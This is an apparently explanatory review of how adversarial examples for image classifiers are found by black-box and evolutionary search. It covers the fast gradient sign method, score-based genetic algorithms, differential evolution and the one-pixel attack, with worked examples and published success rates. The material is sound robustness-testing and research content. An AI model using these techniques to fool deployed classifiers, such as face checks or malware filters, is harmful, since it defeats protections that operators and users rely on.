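# Generating adversarial examples by black-box and evolutionary search

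## Adversarial examples and what a model's answers reveal

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. In the usual illustration, an image classifier correctly identifies a photograph of a panda, then names something else after someone adds a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. Adversarial examples also exist for sound, text and computer files. Despite more than a decade of work on the problem, most state-of-the-art neural-network classifiers are still susceptible, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

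Someone who has the model's weights can calculate an adversarial example more or less directly. Anyone else has to search for one by submitting an input, reading the model's answer, adjusting the input and trying again, which is what "black-box" means in this field. How well the search works depends on how much information each answer contains.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The network turns that list into one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The chosen class is the one with the highest probability, here cat. These probabilities can be misleading, since a network can assign 0.98 to a wrong answer.

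A search starts from a seed input x that the classifier labels correctly, and looks for a perturbation δ, within a stated limit ε, that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder. How much harder depends on the target, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported separate results for a random target, the easiest one and the hardest one. The model stays fixed throughout, unlike in poisoning, which alters the model's training data.

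The definition also requires the true label to stay the same. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) states this as a requirement that a human would still classify the changed input correctly. Most experiments never check this. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, notes that evaluations assume it. Whether the assumption holds for a given input is the question of validity, which matters little for a change of one brightness level but a great deal for a reworded sentence.

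Papers very often report two summary numbers, attack success rate and robust accuracy. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and a search finds adversarial examples for 630 of those 900, the attack success rate is 70%, because the rate is calculated only over images the classifier originally got right. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images still classified correctly under attack, which here is 270 of 1,000, or 27%.

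### How large a small change is

Three measures of size dominate the literature, all of them norms of δ:

- **L∞** is the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|.
- **L2** is the ordinary length of the perturbation, the square root of Σ δᵢ².
- **L0** is the number of pixels that differ at all, however much each one differs.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets each red, green and blue value in the image move up or down by as many as eight steps. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

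A change that is small by one norm can be large by another. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255 alters all 1,024 pixels and gives an L2 length of 1.74, but most people would struggle to see the change. Turning a single black pixel white gives nearly the same L2 length, 1.73, even though it alters only one pixel, by the largest amount possible. Carlini and Wagner used all three norms and declined to say which was best, arguing that none perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

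Conventions for measuring L0 also differ. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change, whereas the formula in *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for testing robustness, counts each changed value, so the same pixel can count as three. An ε is hard to interpret unless its norm and scale are also given.

### Why small changes add up

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". Spammers had evaded simple filters a decade earlier by adding innocent words, but the paper showed that surprisingly small changes could fool a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues used the network's weights to search for the smallest change, measured by L2 length, that produced a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, on networks trained on handwritten digits, photographs and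 video frames.

The direction of these changes mattered far more than their size. On the digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

A classifier with four inputs shows how small changes can add up to flip a label. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and chooses class A when the sum plus a constant is above zero. For one seed input, this total, called the margin, is 1.0. An attacker then changes every input by the same small amount ε in the direction that reduces the margin, lowering the first and third inputs and raising the second and fourth. The margin falls by 2ε + 1ε + 3ε + 2ε = 8ε, so the label flips once ε exceeds 0.125.

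Picking the directions at random works much worse, because just one of the sixteen ways to choose four signs flips the label at ε = 0.13. The next best choice lowers the margin by only 6ε, or 0.78.

The smallest attack on the same model is different under the other norms. Under L2, it is a change proportional to the weights, with a length just over 1/√18, or about 0.236. Under L0, changing the third input alone is enough, provided it can move by more than 1/3.

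*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) centres its explanation on this arithmetic. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the well-chosen change shifts the sum by εmn. If the weights are all about equal in size, a random choice of signs typically shifts it by about εm√n. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, so the well-chosen change shifts the sum nearly 390 times as far as a random one typically does.

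The same idea led to a white-box attack that takes very little compute, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, which shows whether raising each number increases or decreases the error, then moves every number by ε in the direction that increases it. For a linear model, this is exactly the worst change possible under L∞. At ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. A deeper network of a type called maxout got 89.4% of such digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

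It is less clear whether linearity explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's basic assumption, that a network behaves like one linear function near an input, and found that many linear pieces lay between the original images and their adversarial versions. This refutes the assumption as stated, but it weakens the arithmetic behind the explanation less, because a path can cross many pieces with nearly the same slope.

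*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that something similar happens in convolutional networks, the standard design for images, when the weights are random and the sign of the output separates two classes. With high probability, the output at the seed is no larger than some constant a, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance 2a/C. Following the gradient for a distance 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. This distance is on the order of ‖x‖/√d for an input of length ‖x‖ with d numbers. For the photograph above, that is 1/388 of the image's length, times a constant the theorem doesn't specify. The result covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation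 functions, so it makes small adversarial changes unsurprising but doesn't explain those of any particular trained model.

For trained models, the newer candidate explanation is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then overlap, so changing many of them at once can also change the one that decides the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy models that squeezed 100 features into 20 units. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a model drop features that small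 changes easily disrupt, but still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open question.

The rival accounts have much the same practical consequence for someone searching without seeing inside the model. A successful perturbation consists of many tiny changes that push the model's output in the same direction. Blind guessing almost never produces such a combination, so the searcher needs feedback from the model.

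### Who gets which answers

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a search against a trained classifier, the most important knowledge is the answer the classifier returns to each query, or submitted input.

| Access | What comes back | Who is in this position |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, gradients included | The developer; anyone who downloads published weights |
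| Score access | A probability or score for each class, or for the top few | A customer of an online classification service; someone running a model sealed inside secure hardware |
| Label-only access | The chosen class | A user of a face-recognition check that reports only match or no match |
| No queries | Nothing until the final attempt | A malware author whose victim runs a private filter |

Researchers call the methods for the last three rows score-based, decision-based and transfer-based attacks, as in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026).

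The four-input classifier shows how much more a score reveals than a label. Suppose it reports the probability of class A, computed from the margin as 1/(1 + exp(−margin)). The seed gets 0.731, and lowering the first input by 0.1 reduces this to 0.690. These probabilities correspond to margins of 1.0 and 0.8, so the first weight must be 2. Three more queries give the other weights, and the tester can then work out the bias from the seed's margin. With label-only access, the same five queries all return A, which isn't enough to determine any of the weights.

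No one measures a photograph this way, because it would take 150,529 queries and a deep network's slopes change from place to place. Practical searches sample instead. The simplest kind, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes it, tries a random change and keeps it if the correct class's score falls. An attacker who sees only labels gets no such signal until an input is right at the border between two classes. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports that label-only attacks take up to tens of thousands of queries, most of them near-copies of one another.

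A tester who cannot query the target at all can still attack a substitute model they own and hope for transfer, where the same input also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already found evidence of transfer by making adversarial digits against one network and scaling the changes up to 0.1 per pixel. A differently built network trained on the same data misclassified 98% of these digits, and a network trained on entirely separate data misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused errors of under 3%.

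It is hard to say how common each level of access is in practice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that real applications rarely expose scores. Six years later, Suya and colleagues thought that most commercial services return scores for the few most likely classes, and they found only one published attack designed for that case. They built a better one, but it still did worse than an existing attack that used only labels, so published attacks that use more information are not always stronger.

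The best data on outside access come from a survey of 271 people working with AI in industry, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). In the survey, 4.1% said that third parties could reach both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. Asked how many queries an outsider could make, 36.5% answered none, about 15.5% said fewer than a hundred, and about the same share said there was no limit. Another 4.8% chose 100 to 1,000, the range in which most of the black-box attacks the paper compares operate. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media, so these proportions are rough at best.

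The survey covered outsiders, but a developer can also be in the black-box position. Grosse and colleagues point out that deployed models are generally part of larger pipelines. A pipeline may include a decision tree, a rounding step or another company's service, and the gradient stops there even if the developer has all the network's weights. A defence can also make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking. Attacking the network alone is risky because routine steps such as image compression can spoil an adversarial example, as *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes. Searching the whole pipeline from the outside avoids that problem. A developer doing this usually has full scores and no query limit, which is much more access than most outsiders get.

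### A search that needs only a number

Evolutionary algorithms suit these situations because they never ask for a gradient. They need a way to make candidates and a number saying how good each one is. The general loop, following Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, is short:

1. Make a set of random candidate perturbations, the population.
2. Submit each one, added to the seed input, and compute its fitness from the model's answer, for instance how far the correct class's score has dropped.
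3. Select parents, favouring high fitness.
4. Make new candidates by crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and by mutation, which alters a part at random.
5. Submit the new candidates, keep the fittest of old and new as the next population, and return to step 3 until the label changes or the queries run out.

On the four-input classifier, one parent might lower the first input by ε and raise the other three by ε, while another raises the first and last and lowers the middle two. Each parent cuts the margin by 2ε. A child with the first half of one and the second half of the other has all four signs right and cuts the margin by 8ε. At ε = 0.13, both parents leave the margin at 0.74, and the child lowers it to −0.04. Crossover can only recombine changes already in the population, so if no candidate lowers the third input, a mutation has to introduce that change. The search also takes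 many queries: twenty new candidates a round for fifty rounds requires a thousand.

The first well-known success of evolutionary search against deep networks was *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which evolved images from scratch, using the network's confidence in a class as the fitness. Within 50 generations, the search produced patterns that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence but that people could not recognize as anything. These "fooling images" are not adversarial examples in the sense used above, because they had no seed input, no limit on the change and no true label to preserve.

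Nguyen and colleagues showed that an evolutionary search could find images that a deep network classified with high confidence, using only the network's output scores, and that the search's success can depend on how candidate images are encoded. They tested a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they evolved each pixel separately, median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. They then evolved small formulas that generate the whole image, so that one mutation could alter a shape or a repeated pattern, and the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

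## Stating the test as a search problem

Before running an evolutionary search, the tester must define success, the fitness function and the perturbations the search can represent. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting models from score-based attacks, describes the usual setup. Given a seed, a perturbation limit and a budget of n queries, the tester tries to minimize the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds if this difference drops below zero before the queries run out, and fails otherwise.

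### Choices that come before the search

An untargeted goal takes far fewer queries to reach than a targeted one. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, attacked Inception-v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, with a method that chooses where to move using the scores of random nearby candidates. The median successful run took 1,072 queries when any wrong label would do and 7,651 when the label was fixed in advance. A targeted test is worth the extra queries when one particular mistake matters more than the rest.

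The perturbation limit can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) tested seven optimisers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. In one group of runs, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 2.6% of seeds at an L∞ limit of 0.01, 61% at 0.1 and 97% at 0.2. The largest limit is 51 brightness steps out of 255, which is arguably not a slight change.

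A success rate also means little if the attack can exceed the limit. In *Art-Attack*, Williams and Li (2022) compared their method with AutoZOOM, an earlier attack that widens its search until it succeeds and then tries to shrink the change. AutoZOOM fooled the model on every image, but never within the limit of 0.05. The largest change it made to each image averaged more than 0.4.

Query budgets differ widely between papers. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) used 70 candidates for 600 generations on small images, or 42,000 queries, and twice as many on ImageNet. Williams and Li allowed 10,000 queries, and Zarzecki and Arabas chose settings that allow 250,000. Some papers count iterations instead, which can understate the number of queries. SimBA, an attack that adds or subtracts one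 fixed pattern at a time, uses 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration in the experiments in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026), so that paper's 10,000 iterations come to about 14,000 to 15,000 queries.

Most searches stop at the first wrong label or when the budget runs out. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, set no budget and let each search run until it succeeded, so their success rate was 100% by construction and only the size of the perturbations is informative. A tester who wants the smallest change, rather than any change within ε, has to keep searching after the first success. Zarzecki and Arabas's simple local search does this by revisiting every number it changed and using binary search to find how far each change can shrink before the correct label returns.

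The query count should also include failed runs. Roith and colleagues limited several methods to changing a single pixel. On Inception-v3, one method succeeded on 4.3% of images and another on 7.5%. Counting only successful runs, the first averaged 32 queries and the second 1,131. With failed runs included, the averages were 9,571 and 9,325, so the second method used slightly fewer queries.

Seeds should be a random sample of the images the model classifies correctly. The choice of sample matters most for adversarially trained models. On one such network, Tariolle and Yger found that for most of their 50 seeds, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed after using the whole budget. It succeeded later than that on only nine or ten. A bigger budget would barely change the success rate on a model like that, though it might change with a different sample of 50 images.

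A paper should report all of these choices with its results. Lapid and colleagues complain that many papers compare their results with earlier ones obtained under a different norm or level of access.

### What the fitness rewards

Different fitness functions can favour different candidates. The image in the earlier example has probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox. Candidate 1 changes these to 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24, and candidate 2 changes them to 0.52, 0.40 and 0.08. Their perturbations have L2 lengths of 0.9 and 1.6. Below, y is the true class, t is a target class (here dog), and the logarithms are natural.

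| Fitness, higher is better | Formula | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | −p_y | **−0.50** | −0.52 |
| Margin | max over k ≠ y of log p_k, minus log p_y | −0.65 | **−0.26** |
| Log odds of a target | log p_t − log Σ p_i over i ≠ t | −1.05 | **−0.41** |
| Margin with a size penalty, λ = 1 | margin fitness − λ‖δ‖₂ | **−1.55** | −1.86 |

Candidate 2 is closer to a wrong label, because the probability of dog is nearly as high as that of cat. The first fitness function still ranks candidate 1 higher, since it depends only on how far the true class's probability falls. Tariolle and Yger call the result class drift, in which the search raises the probability of one wrong class, then another, and wastes queries on classes it later drops. With a thousand classes, the true class can fall to 5% and still be the top prediction if every other class is below 5%.

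The margin fixes this by tracking the highest-scoring wrong class. Tariolle and Yger compared the two fitness functions on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, using Square Attack, which tries random square patches. The attack succeeded 85.0% of the time when the fitness used only the true class and 98.7% with the margin. They got nearly the same gain, reaching 98.0%, by running the first fitness briefly and then targeting whichever wrong class scored highest at that point. In a companion test with a smaller budget, targeting a random wrong class cut Square Attack's success from 81% to 53% and SimBA's from 43% to 14%. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses a close relative of the margin, raising the log probability of the strongest wrong class and choosing that class again at every query.

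Drift probably matters less with few classes, as Tariolle and Yger acknowledge. With two classes it disappears, because the true-class probability is a fixed function of the margin, so both rank candidates in the same order. Targeting a particular rival class also made no significant difference on their adversarially trained networks.

Tariolle and Yger say that the margin needs logits, which would rule it out for a service that returns only probabilities. This seems too strict, because softmax divides every class's exponentiated logit by the same total, so log p_y − log p_k equals the difference between the two logits. The real obstacle is rounding. If a two-class model's margin falls from 10 to 9, the true class's probability goes from 0.99995 to 0.99988, and a service that reports two decimals returns 1.00 both times, so the search gets no signal that the margin fell. The margin can also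 stall when two wrong classes alternate as the closest competitor and a step that raises one lowers the other.

The log odds of a target class come from Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks. They found that pushing the other classes down as well was more efficient than using the target's score alone, and they added the logarithms for numerical stability. Pushing the other classes down can't fully explain the gain in efficiency, because probabilities add up to one. The other classes' total is therefore 1 − p_t, and the log odds rank candidates exactly as p_t does.

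Using log odds instead of the raw target probability changes the spacing between candidates' scores. The algorithm picks parents with probabilities given by a softmax of their fitness. With the raw probability and no further scaling, a candidate with a target probability of 0.01 is only 1.009 times as likely to be picked as one with 0.001. With the log odds, it is about ten times as likely. A method that uses only the candidates' ranking would not benefit, because the ranking stays the same.

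With this fitness, the search stalls when the target class's probability starts so low that the service rounds it to zero or leaves it out of a short list of top classes. Requiring positive log odds is also slightly stricter than necessary. An attack that gives the target a probability of 0.40 succeeds if no other class exceeds 0.40, even though the target's log odds are negative.

Testers add the size penalty when they want a small perturbation as well as a wrong label. Lapid and colleagues added λ‖δ‖₂, with λ = 1, because most of the examples they evolved were at the very edge of the permitted range. The penalty can outweigh the label, as it does in the table, where candidate 1 wins because it is smaller. A search that starts at the seed can get stuck there if every small step increases the penalty more than it improves the margin.

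Evidence for the penalty is mixed. On CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues got only small reductions in average L2 length, from 3.43 to 3.42 in one setting. Zarzecki and Arabas report a much larger effect on success rate. At ε = 0.2, their genetic algorithm succeeded 57% of the time without a penalty, 97% with a weight of 0.1, and 64% with a weight of 100. The decline at the highest weight makes sense because the penalty there runs to hundreds of points, while the label contributes only a few. The initial rise is harder to trust because, in the CIFAR-10 runs without a penalty, every recorded success came at the first step. This suggests that those searches found no adversarial examples beyond those in their random starting population, so something other than the lack of a penalty may have been wrong with them.

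Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, avoid the weight because, they argue, results are too sensitive to it. They treat the true-class probability and the size of δ as two separate objectives and keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. The tester chooses from that set at the end. If the question is only whether an adversarial example exists within ε, the tester needs neither the weight nor the second objective.

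### How to write down a perturbation

A search can work on a list of numbers shorter than δ, called the encoding, and turn each list into a full-size perturbation just before the query. The main options for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph compare as follows.

| Encoding | Numbers to search | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 150,528 | Nothing |
| P pixels, each with a position and a colour | 5P | Many tiny changes that add up |
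| A 50-by-50 colour grid, enlarged | 7,500 | Detail finer than about 4.5 pixels |
| 100 transparent circles | 700 | Patterns that 100 discs cannot draw |

Searching over every pixel can require too many queries to be practical. Alzantot and colleagues calculate that a single step against Inception-v3, which uses images of 299 by 299 pixels, takes 536,406 queries if the attacker measures the slope for each input value separately.

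Searching a shorter list takes fewer queries because random changes to it are less likely to cancel out. By the earlier arithmetic for weights of equal size, random signs typically achieve 1/388 of the best possible shift when the search sets every number in the photograph. On the 50-by-50 grid they achieve 1/87, a share 4.5 times as large.

A coarse grid may reduce the largest possible shift in the score, though. In the four-input classifier, with weights (2, −1, 3, −2), that shift is 8ε. If one number controls the first two inputs and another controls the last two, the weights in each pair partly cancel, to 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 − 2 = 1, and the largest shift falls to 2ε. The search then has half as many numbers to set but needs four times the ε to flip the label. Pairing the first input with the third and the second with the fourth would have kept the full 8ε. A coarse grid relies on neighbouring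 pixels moving the score the same way, and if they don't, the search can miss adversarial examples that exist.

The few-pixel encoding makes large changes in a few places instead of accumulating tiny ones, so it suits an L0 limit. The well-known one-pixel attack uses this encoding with a single pixel, which takes five numbers. The search is still hard, because moving the change to the next pixel can completely change its effect. Roith and colleagues had success rates of at most about 15% on ImageNet with one pixel. They point out that if each of the three colour values can only be set to its minimum or maximum, there are 8 × 224² = 401,408 possible attacks, so a tester with that many queries could simply try them all.

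Williams and Li took their encoding from evolutionary art, in which programs evolve overlapping shapes until they resemble a picture. A circle takes seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. Rectangles take eight and triangles ten. Art-Attack draws all the shapes over the seed image, then clips the result so that no value moves by more than ε. It keeps a single solution rather than a population. Each round changes some of one shape's numbers, or the order in which the shapes overlap, and the new version replaces the old one only if its fitness is higher.

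Williams and Li tested this on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. They used 100 correctly classified images, targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, set ε = 0.05 and allowed up to 10,000 queries. Attacks with five circles (35 numbers) reached the target in 54% to 59% of attempts. With 100 circles (700 numbers), they reached it in 94% to 99%, and successful attacks took fewer queries on average. With triangles and rectangles, however, adding more shapes eventually lowered the success rate. Williams and Li suspect that circles did best because their capped radius kept the changes local.

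Even with its worst settings, Art-Attack beat GenAttack searching an 8-by-8 colour grid. The attacks differ in both search method and encoding, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the result.

Roith and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they kept the optimiser and changed the encoding. The method failed on 1.6% of seeds with a coarse grid, and on 29.6% when its numbers described the size and position of 50 squares. The squares take only 150 numbers, but a short encoding doesn't help if small changes to it don't improve the result. Here the search could move and resize the squares but not change the colours they were first given.

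The encoding also has to keep each change within ε. The simplest way is to clip the result before the query, but then many different lists produce the same image and get the same fitness. Two alternatives are to move each candidate back inside the limit after every step, or to write each change as ε·tanh(w), which cannot exceed ε for any w. In a targeted CIFAR-10 test of one evolution strategy, Roith and colleagues found that clipping took 984 queries on average and the tanh version took 840.

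### One generation by hand

The earlier crossover example on the four-input classifier followed only one child, but a full generation also includes the opposite child. The seed's margin is 1.0, the limit is now ε = 0.15, and every candidate moves each input up or down by exactly 0.15. The fitness is the negative of the margin, so a lower margin is better. A penalty on L2 length would not change the candidates' ranking, because they all have the same length, 0.30.

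Parent A has signs (−, +, +, +). Multiplying each change by its weight gives −0.30 − 0.15 + 0.45 − 0.30 = −0.30, so the margin falls to 0.7. Parent B has signs (+, +, −, +), which gives +0.30 − 0.15 − 0.45 − 0.30 = −0.60 and a margin of 0.4. Neither parent flips the label. Crossover then joins the first half of A to the second half of B.

| Input | Signs | Margin | Probability of the correct class |
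|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | no change | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| Parent A | (−, +, +, +) | 0.7 | 0.668 |
| Parent B | (+, +, −, +) | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| Child: A's first half, B's second | (−, +, −, +) | −0.2 | 0.450 |
| The opposite child | (+, +, +, +) | 1.3 | 0.786 |

The child has a negative margin, so the label flips after three queries. The opposite child would have been worse than the untouched seed. In a linear model, the two children must lower the margin by the same total as their parents, because they divide the same changes between them. The parents lower it by a total of 0.9, so if one child lowers it by 1.2, the other must raise it by 0.3. Crossover only gives a chance of combining the helpful changes in one candidate, and selection discards the other. Mutation could also have produced the successful child by reversing parent B's first sign.

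All this assumes that each input's effect does not depend on the other inputs. Suppose the margin also contains the term 40·δ₁δ₃, so that the first and third inputs interact. Both parents move these two inputs in opposite directions, which makes the term −0.9 and lowers their margins to −0.2 and −0.5, so both now fool the classifier. The child moves the two inputs in the same direction, which makes the term +0.9 and raises its margin to 0.7, so it does not fool the classifier. The opposite child does even worse, with a margin of 2.2.

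Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoCo-EA* that this happens in real networks, because picking each value at random from either parent breaks up patterns that work only as a whole. Their standard genetic algorithm succeeded on 93.3% of CIFAR-10 images under an L∞ limit of 8/255, with an average of 12,329 queries, but on only 6.7% under an L2 limit of 0.5. Replacing the crossover step with one that follows the model's gradients raised both rates to 100%. A black-box tester can't use this replacement, however, and access to gradients could by itself account for much of the gain.

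More direct evidence comes from blending perturbations along a straight line. On ImageNet, when the two parents came from different images, the blends fooled the model on both images only about 12% to 37% of the time. The losses were largest in such cases, whereas an ordinary search breeds perturbations for a single seed.

Crossover should therefore work best when ε is small enough that the network's slopes stay nearly constant, and when parents exchange whole blocks, which keeps local patterns together. Lapid and colleagues swap the run of pixels between two random points, and found that this worked better than cutting at a single point.

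A tester with score access can also measure the interaction directly by submitting each half of a perturbation alone and then both together. In the linear model, the child's first half lowers the margin by 0.45, its second half by 0.75, and the two together by 1.20, which is the sum of the separate effects. With the extra term, the halves alone still lower the margin by 0.45 and 0.75, but together they lower it by only 0.30.

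## Genetic algorithms and differential evolution with the model's scores

The one-pixel attack (2017) and GenAttack (2018) are evolutionary attacks that use the model's scores. The first changes a single pixel by any amount, while the second changes nearly every pixel by a small amount. Many later methods change more than one pixel but far fewer than GenAttack does, usually with a smaller query budget.

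### Differential evolution on a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched over the pixel's position and colour with differential evolution, which makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones. In its standard form, the update is

v = x₁ + F · (x₂ − x₃)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three different candidates picked at random and F sets the size of the step. Su and colleagues used F = 0.5.

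Suppose the three candidates are at positions (12, 20), (18, 9) and (14, 15), with red values of 200, 90 and 150. The second minus the third is (4, −6) in position and −60 in red. Adding half of this difference to the first candidate gives a child at (14, 17) with a red value of 170.

The step size therefore depends on how spread out the population is. Early on, the candidates lie all over the image, so the differences are large and the children land far apart. Once the survivors gather in one area, the differences shrink and the search becomes local.

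The paper prints the update with a plus sign, as x₁ + F(x₂ + x₃). This is probably a misprint, because *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) prints the same plus but describes the term as a difference. Taken literally, the plus would ruin the search by making the children's values too large. The child in the example would have a red value of 320, above the maximum of 255. On average, each value would be twice the population's mean, so with a newly initialized population on a 32-pixel-wide image, about half the children would fall outside the image on each axis.

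The full attack runs as follows:

1. Draw 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. Query the model with each one. On CIFAR-10, the fitness is the target class's probability. On ImageNet, where the attack was untargeted, the search lowers the true class's probability instead.
3. Make 400 children with the formula above, one for each place in the population.
4. Compare each child only with the candidate already in its place, and keep the fitter of the two.
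5. Repeat for up to 100 generations. The search stops early if the target's probability passes 50% on CIFAR-10 or the true class's falls below 5% on ImageNet.

A full run takes about 40,000 queries. Comparing each child with only one rival keeps the population varied, because a single very good candidate can't fill the population with its offspring.

Differential evolution normally includes a crossover step, in which the child takes some of its numbers from the candidate it is about to compete with. The one-pixel attack leaves this out. In their 2018 paper, which allowed five pixels, Su and colleagues tried nine combinations of crossover rates for position and colour. The success rate on one network stayed between 70.9% and 72.3%, and was highest with both kinds of crossover nearly switched off. With 500 images, differences this small could easily be chance, but there is no sign that crossover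 helped. Su and colleagues suggest that a position and a colour work only as a pair. If so, crossover breaks up useful combinations, as it did in the four-input classifier once two of its inputs interacted.

Raising F from 0.1 to 0.9 also had little effect on the success rate, which rose from 70.6% to 72.0%, but the average change to a colour value grew from 20 to 26 brightness steps.

### What the one-pixel success rates mean

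The main results come from a version of CIFAR-10 that the competition site Kaggle distributes, in which many images are rotated, clipped or blurred, or contain bad pixels. Su and colleagues also ran the attack on the original, cleaner test set. The table gives untargeted success rates.

| Test | All Convolutional Network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, differential evolution | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
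| Kaggle images, random one-pixel changes | 49.7% | 41.7% | 15.6% |
| Original images, differential evolution | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

The Kaggle runs included seeds that the network already misclassified, and treated the network's prediction as the true label. The runs on original images used only correctly classified seeds, so the last row is closer to the attack success rate defined earlier.

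Misclassified seeds probably don't account for most of the gap. The paper lists accuracies of 85% to 88% for the three networks. If those figures hold for the Kaggle seeds, the attack must have worked on at least 57% of the correctly classified ones, even if every misclassified seed counted as a success. More likely, the networks were less confident about the noisier images, so a smaller perturbation was enough to change the label.

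Another difference is that the Kaggle rates came from nine targeted runs per image, one for each wrong class, with a success counted if any of the nine worked. This seems to matter little, since Su and colleagues calculated the rate both ways on the original images and the results differed by at most 3.2 percentage points.

The comparison with random changes is harder to interpret because the paper gives two different budgets for the random search. One is 100 tries per image, and the other is 80,000 evaluations, the same as for differential evolution. If one possible change in 10,000 flips an image's label, 100 random tries have a 1% chance of finding such a change, and 80,000 tries will almost certainly find one. If the budget was 100 tries, the table mostly shows that more queries find more adversarial examples. With either budget, random changes did well enough on the first two networks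 to suggest that label-flipping pixels are common in those images. They seem to be rarer on VGG16, where the guided search found four times as many adversarial examples as the random search.

The paper didn't test the simple alternative of trying every attack that follows Roith and colleagues' idea of setting each colour value to its minimum or maximum. A CIFAR-10 image has only 8 × 32² = 8,192 such attacks, while differential evolution used 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on average for each adversarial image it found. Trying all 8,192 would miss intermediate colours, but it would take fewer queries and show for certain whether an attack of that kind exists.

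On ImageNet, the attack fooled the older network AlexNet on 16% of 150 images. Su and colleagues kept the same budget even though these images have about 50 times as many pixels.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, measured how much the changed pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting only those the network had classified correctly, and succeeded on 59% with LeNet, a small early network, and on 33% with a ResNet. They then applied each successful colour change to a random pixel in the same image, where it still worked 4.9% of the time on LeNet and 3.1% on the ResNet. When they applied it to a randomly chosen neighbour of the original pixel, it worked 33.1% of the time on LeNet and 31.3% on the ResNet.

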